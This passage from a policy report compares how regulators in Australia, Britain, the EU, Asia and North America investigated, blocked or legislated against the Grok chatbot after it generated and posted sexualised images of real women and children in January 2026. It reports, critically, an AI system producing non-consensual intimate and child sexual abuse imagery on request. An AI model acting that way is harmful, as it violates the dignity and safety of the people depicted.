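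The charge of overreach has had more success in court. In the *Baumgarten* case, eSafety concluded that a user's post fell short of the legal threshold for adult cyber abuse, but still asked X to check it against X's own rules. X then withheld the post in Australia. The Full Federal Court upheld a finding that the tribunal could review eSafety's request. eSafety replies that informal requests help complainants quickly and reduce the regulatory burden on companies. The RES ruling went further, finding that eSafety had applied a binding standard to a company that the standard did not cover.

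X's challenges have also made eSafety more cautious. Since X contested an order to remove footage of a bishop's stabbing in Sydney in 2024, eSafety has relied more on the Classification Board, and less on its own assessment, to decide whether material is illegal. A standard application to the board can take up to 20 business days. Grok posted its images within moments of a request, so eSafety could not have kept up if it had waited for the board.

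In November 2026 eSafety called for powers to examine companies' systems directly. It can already test a service from the outside, as it did with Roblox, but those tests show only how the service responds to the tester. To judge whether xAI's safeguards were adequate in January, eSafety needs the company's records of what users requested and what its filters blocked.

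## What regulators in other countries did

### Blocks and requests

Three governments in South-East Asia blocked Grok within a week, a step eSafety had no power to take. Indonesia blocked it first, on 10 January 2026. Its communications minister, Meutya Hafid, called non-consensual sexual deepfakes a serious violation of human rights and dignity. Malaysia's communications regulator suspended access the next day, and the Philippines followed on 16 January, citing its laws against child pornography and cybercrime.

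None of the blocks lasted long. The Philippines lifted its block after five days, when xAI committed to removing tools that raised child safety concerns. Malaysia restored access on 23 January because X had announced extra safeguards. These may have been the ones X had announced for all users on 14 January. Indonesia restored access on 1 February, on the condition that it could block Grok again if violations continued. The three countries acted quickly, but blocking Grok's website and app does not stop the Grok account from replying on X, where it had posted the millions of images that researchers counted.

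Japan's Cabinet Office summoned X's Japanese subsidiary on 9 January, gave it written questions and raised the possibility of formal guidance under the country's AI Promotion Act, which has no penalties. A week later the minister responsible, Kimi Onoda, said X had not replied.

Three Democratic senators in the United States, Ron Wyden, Ed Markey and Ben Ray Luján, asked Apple and Google in January to remove X and Grok from their app stores. A campaign called Get Grok Gone made a similar demand on 15 January. Both apps stayed available. The senators had no binding code or finding of a breach to rely on, unlike eSafety when it had the video chat app OmeTV removed from the same stores.

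On 14 January, X said the Grok account would stop editing real people into revealing clothing, and California's attorney general announced an investigation the same day. By then, eSafety and the British regulator Ofcom had written to the company, and two countries had blocked the chatbot. The British prime minister, Keir Starmer, had said that all options were on the table, and Musk had replied that the government wanted "any excuse for censorship". A report carried in Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's *EU Commission launches inquiry under DSA into X over sexually explicit images* attributes X's change of course to European regulators. The dates fit several other explanations equally well, and most of the fall in revealing images came before the announcement, so nobody outside the company can attribute the change to any one measure.

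### Ofcom's case against X

Ofcom contacted X on 5 January and gave it until 9 January to explain itself. X met the deadline, according to RTTNews' *UK's Ofcom Launches Probe Into X Over Online Safety Concerns*. Emails that eSafety later released show that on 9 January, Australian time, Ofcom asked eSafety what it knew before deciding what to do next. eSafety replied with an outline of its own questions and case, but each regulator still had to obtain evidence from X under its own law.

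Neither office has published what X told it about Grok. When someone requested X's reply to Ofcom's questions, Ofcom cited an absolute exemption in freedom of information law, so it did not have to weigh the public interest.

Ofcom opened a formal investigation into X on 12 January under the UK's Online Safety Act 2023. Ofcom's *Investigation into X Internet Unlimited Company* (2026) sets out the duties of the company, which provides X in Britain. It must adequately assess the risk of illegal content, take proportionate measures to keep users from encountering the most serious kinds, and remove illegal content swiftly once aware of it. The most serious kinds include intimate image abuse of adults and child sexual abuse material. If Ofcom has reasonable grounds to believe the company failed in these duties, it must issue a provisional notice and let the company respond before making a final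 decision. The maximum fine is £18 million or 10% of qualifying worldwide revenue, whichever is greater.

Ofcom called X's restrictions of 14 January a "welcome development" the next day but continued its investigation, according to CMS's *Grok in deep trouble over deepfakes?*. On 3 February it concluded that xAI was outside its jurisdiction (Digital Policy Alert, 2026). Digital Watch's *Ofcom expands scrutiny of X over Grok deepfake concerns* explains that the British Act covers a chatbot only if it lets users interact with one another, provides search or produces pornography. Ofcom could therefore investigate Grok as a feature of X, but not xAI itself. In February and March its researchers planned to test X and the Grok feature from accounts and devices Ofcom controlled.

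Ofcom found that accounts that had not proved their age could still see some of the pornography behind X's age checks. X fixed the fault, which is the only known change the investigation has produced. On 14 October Ofcom set aside the part of the case about protecting children from pornography, without making a finding, to concentrate on illegal content. It said the fault was not directly related to the reports about Grok that had led to the case. Ofcom was still gathering evidence for the rest of the investigation and promised a further update before the end of the year. In May X made commitments to Ofcom about hate and terror content, but Figueiredo (2026), in *X commitments on illegal content separate from Grok probe, UK regulator says*, reported that they were separate from the Grok case.

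Ofcom can ask a court to have internet providers block a service, but this is not quick. In *Online Safety Act*, a letter from Ofcom to a House of Lords committee, Griffiths (2026) says that even an interim order requires nearly as much evidence as a full one. Ofcom must also show that the breach is continuing. If X's January changes brought it into compliance, Ofcom could still fine it for the earlier failure but could not seek a block. Griffiths suggests a new power to order a company to take urgent action during an investigation. eSafety has a similar problem, since it must show two breaches before it can ask a court to make a service unavailable.

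### The European Commission's case

The European Commission opened its case against X on 26 January under the Digital Services Act (DSA), the EU's main law on large online platforms. Articles 34 and 35 require such platforms to assess and reduce "systemic" risks, according to *European Commission investigates Grok's DSA compliance* (Bellissens, 2026). These risks arise from a service as a whole and include the spread of illegal content and gender-based violence. A Commission official told reporters at the time that X's new restrictions had not convinced the Commission.

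According to the European Commission's *Commission investigates Grok and X's recommender systems under the Digital Services Act* (2026), the Commission must establish whether X diligently assessed and reduced the risks of adding Grok to its platform, and whether X sent it a special risk report before introducing features with a critical impact on the platform's risks. A failure to send the report would probably be easier to prove, because it depends mainly on whether the report exists and whether Grok's features were important enough to require one.

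X's three annual risk reports are likely to be important evidence. Vergnolle found that none of them mentioned Grok. In one, X acknowledged that child sexual abuse material was a "highly adversarial area" but still classed its spread as a "low risk item". X could argue that Grok is a separate service and did not belong in the reports. Vergnolle studied the legal and technical links between them and concluded that Grok is either part of X or a related system that X had to assess. In Europe, this question determines what X should have reported. Australia has a similar question about whether Grok's public account belongs to X or to xAI.

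The case was still undecided on 3 December, according to Vergnolle. Such delays are not unusual. The Commission opened proceedings against Meta in April 2024 and published preliminary findings on scam advertisements only in December 2026. According to the European Commission's *Commission preliminarily finds Meta in breach of the Digital Services Act* (2026), a company can reply to such findings before any final decision, and a fine can reach 6% of worldwide turnover. The Commission fined X €120 million in December 2025 for other breaches. It accepted X's proposed remedies for those breaches in July 2026, according to Satellifacts' *DSA : Bruxelles accepte les mesures correctives du réseau social X* (2026).

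The British, European and Australian cases differ most in which images and which services they cover:

| Case | Opened | Covers sexual images of adults | Covers Grok's own website and app | Maximum fine |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| eSafety on X | October 2025 | No | No | A$54.6 million, but under the social media code only after X disobeys a direction |
| eSafety on xAI | January 2026 | No | Yes | A$54.6 million |
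| Ofcom on X | 12 January 2026 | Yes | No | £18 million or 10% of worldwide revenue, whichever is greater |
| European Commission on X | 26 January 2026 | Yes | No | 6% of worldwide turnover |

Australia can investigate xAI directly, but only over material involving children, while Britain and the EU can act over images of adults, but only on X. None of the four cases covers a woman if someone used Grok's own app to create an image of her undressed and didn't post it on X.

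### Prosecutors and privacy regulators

Criminal law applies regardless of the type of online service a company provides. In France, MPs Arthur Delaporte and Eric Bothorel contacted prosecutors on 2 January, and government ministers also reported the images. The Paris prosecutor's office added the complaints to its existing investigation of X. According to itmania.hu's *Franciaország nyomozást indít az AI által lemeztelenített nők deepfake-jei ügyében*, the offence carries up to two years in prison and a €60,000 fine.

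French investigators searched X's Paris offices on 3 February, with help from the EU police agency Europol. The investigation had begun with alleged abuse of algorithms and fraudulent data extraction, and grown to include Holocaust denial and sexual deepfakes. Prosecutors summoned Musk and X's former chief executive, Linda Yaccarino, for 20 April, but Musk did not attend.

On 7 May the case passed to investigating judges. The prosecutor asked them to place Musk, Yaccarino, X Corp, xAI and its holding company under formal investigation, which can lead to trial, according to Reuters' *Paris public prosecutor opens judicial investigation into Elon Musk and X* (2026). If any of them ignored a summons, the judges could issue a warrant with the same effect as placing them under formal investigation. Johanna Brousse, the head of the prosecutor's cybercrime section, was still calling for the formal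 investigations in August, according to Noude's *Elon Musk : qui est Johanna Brousse* (2026). The judges had apparently not done so by then, and no later decision is known.

By 14 January, Irish police were investigating 200 reports of child abuse images made with Grok. By 3 March they had 244 Grok investigations, about half of which involved child sexual abuse material. Australia has about five times Ireland's population, but eSafety's complaints teams had received only 21 complaints about Grok, in counts that ended on 6 and 15 January. Police investigations and complaints to a regulator are different measures, but the contrast suggests that eSafety received few complaints partly because people went elsewhere for help.

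In the United States, California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, opened an investigation on 14 January into whether xAI had broken state law, and sent the company a cease-and-desist letter two days later. No outcome is known. Virginia and Oregon sued SpaceX and X Corp in November. Virginia alleges that the defendants saw sexualised images of real people as a market opportunity, according to Le Fil IA's *Des États américains poursuivent SpaceX en justice à propos des deepfakes* (2026). Before the lawsuits, SpaceX had estimated the legal risks linked to Grok at more than €460 million in its filing for a stock market listing, according to Clubic's *Malgré ses promesses, Grok continue d’héberger des deepfakes sexuels non consentis* (2026).

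Privacy regulators could deal with the gap that the platform investigations left, because a photo of an identifiable person is personal data whether the person is an adult or a child and whether the altered version appears on X or in a private app. Britain's Information Commissioner opened investigations into X and xAI on 3 February. Ireland's Data Protection Commission began investigating X that month under the EU's General Data Protection Regulation. It is examining whether X had a lawful basis for using the photos, built privacy protections into the system and assessed the risks beforehand.

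Canada's Privacy Commissioner found in June that Grok's image generation had violated Canadian privacy law. The commissioner had no power to impose a fine, but the finding came within six months of the images. eSafety had not published a finding by late November.

### New bans and old rules

The most direct new law is the EU's ban on AI systems that produce non-consensual intimate images or child sexual abuse material, which began to apply on 2 December 2026. In November 2025, the Commission had proposed amending the AI Act, mainly to simplify it. The European Parliament announced in mid-January that it would push for a ban because of Grok, according to Eunews (2026), and two of its committees backed the amended text in March by 101 votes to 9. The EU got from the scandal to a working ban in eleven months partly because a suitable bill was already under way.

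The EU ban covers lifelike pictures, video and sound that depict a recognisable person in a sexual act, or their intimate parts, without that person's explicit consent (Faisal, 2026, *EU Bans AI 'Nudify' Apps and Non-Consensual Sexual Deepfakes From December 2*). Companies may not sell a system built to make such material, or one without reasonable safety measures to prevent it (Law Society of Ireland, 2026, *EU bodies agree ban on 'nudification' apps*). Fines can reach €35 million or 7% of worldwide turnover.

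The EU ban fits Grok better than Australia's new power over nudify services because it requires safety measures. The Australian power depends on what an app is predominantly designed or used for, so a general chatbot can fall outside it. Under the EU ban, a company is responsible for weak safeguards even if most people use its product for something else. The ban also protects adults and applies to Grok's own website and app.

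But it probably would not have applied to most of the pictures Grok posted on X in January, because a bikini or underwear usually covers the "intimate parts". Canadian MPs tried to fix this in April by amending a criminal law bill to include AI-generated and "nearly nude" images. They voted down a broader proposal that would have included transparent swimwear and pictures of people covered in blood or bruises.

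On 12 January the British government said it planned to ban nudify apps, and that an offence of creating non-consensual intimate images with AI would be brought into force that week. In September Ofcom (2026) warned companies that they had only weeks left to introduce measures against the spread of illegal intimate images and deepfakes.

A day after the EU ban began, nine of the ten most popular nudify websites were still accessible in the EU, according to NewsIreland.EU's *EU bans AI ‘nudification’ but apps still online* (2026). One day is too short to judge the law, but it had been unclear for months how it would be enforced. In June, Tech Policy Press' *EU Lawmakers Move to Ban AI Nudifiers But Enforcement Remains Unclear* quoted a national regulator as saying that the EU had not yet settled how national authorities and the Commission's AI Office would divide the work. Both now have enforcement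 roles. On the first day of the ban, the Commission asked Apple, Google and Meta what they were doing to keep such apps off their services, according to its *EU ban on AI ‘nudification' apps starts to apply*. The Commission is also consulting on draft guidelines until 8 January 2027.

Michael McNamara, one of the two members of the European Parliament who led work on the ban, argues that new law was necessary. He told Euronews (2026) that there was "perceived to be a lacuna in the law" on deepfakes. In a statement quoted in *EU ban on AI nudification apps takes effect* (Kitson, 2026), he said that victims had had to seek a remedy after finding an image, whereas the ban would stop the abuse "at source". Vergnolle doubts that adding provisions is better than vigorously enforcing existing ones. She argues that if the Commission cannot secure meaningful consequences over child sexual abuse material,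 which is the most clearly illegal content, it will struggle with more contested harms.

Vergnolle and McNamara are partly talking about different services. The DSA already applied to Grok inside X, so for those images Vergnolle is right that Europe lacked enforcement rather than law. McNamara's argument is stronger for standalone nudify apps, which the DSA does not cover, as Tech Policy Press' *EU Moves to Regulate AI Nudification But Key Challenges Remain* points out. In Australia, the law was the larger problem for adults, because eSafety had no standard to enforce against a generator that undressed them. Europe now has a rule against such generators, but the Commission must help enforce it while the US administration presses it to be more lenient with American platforms.
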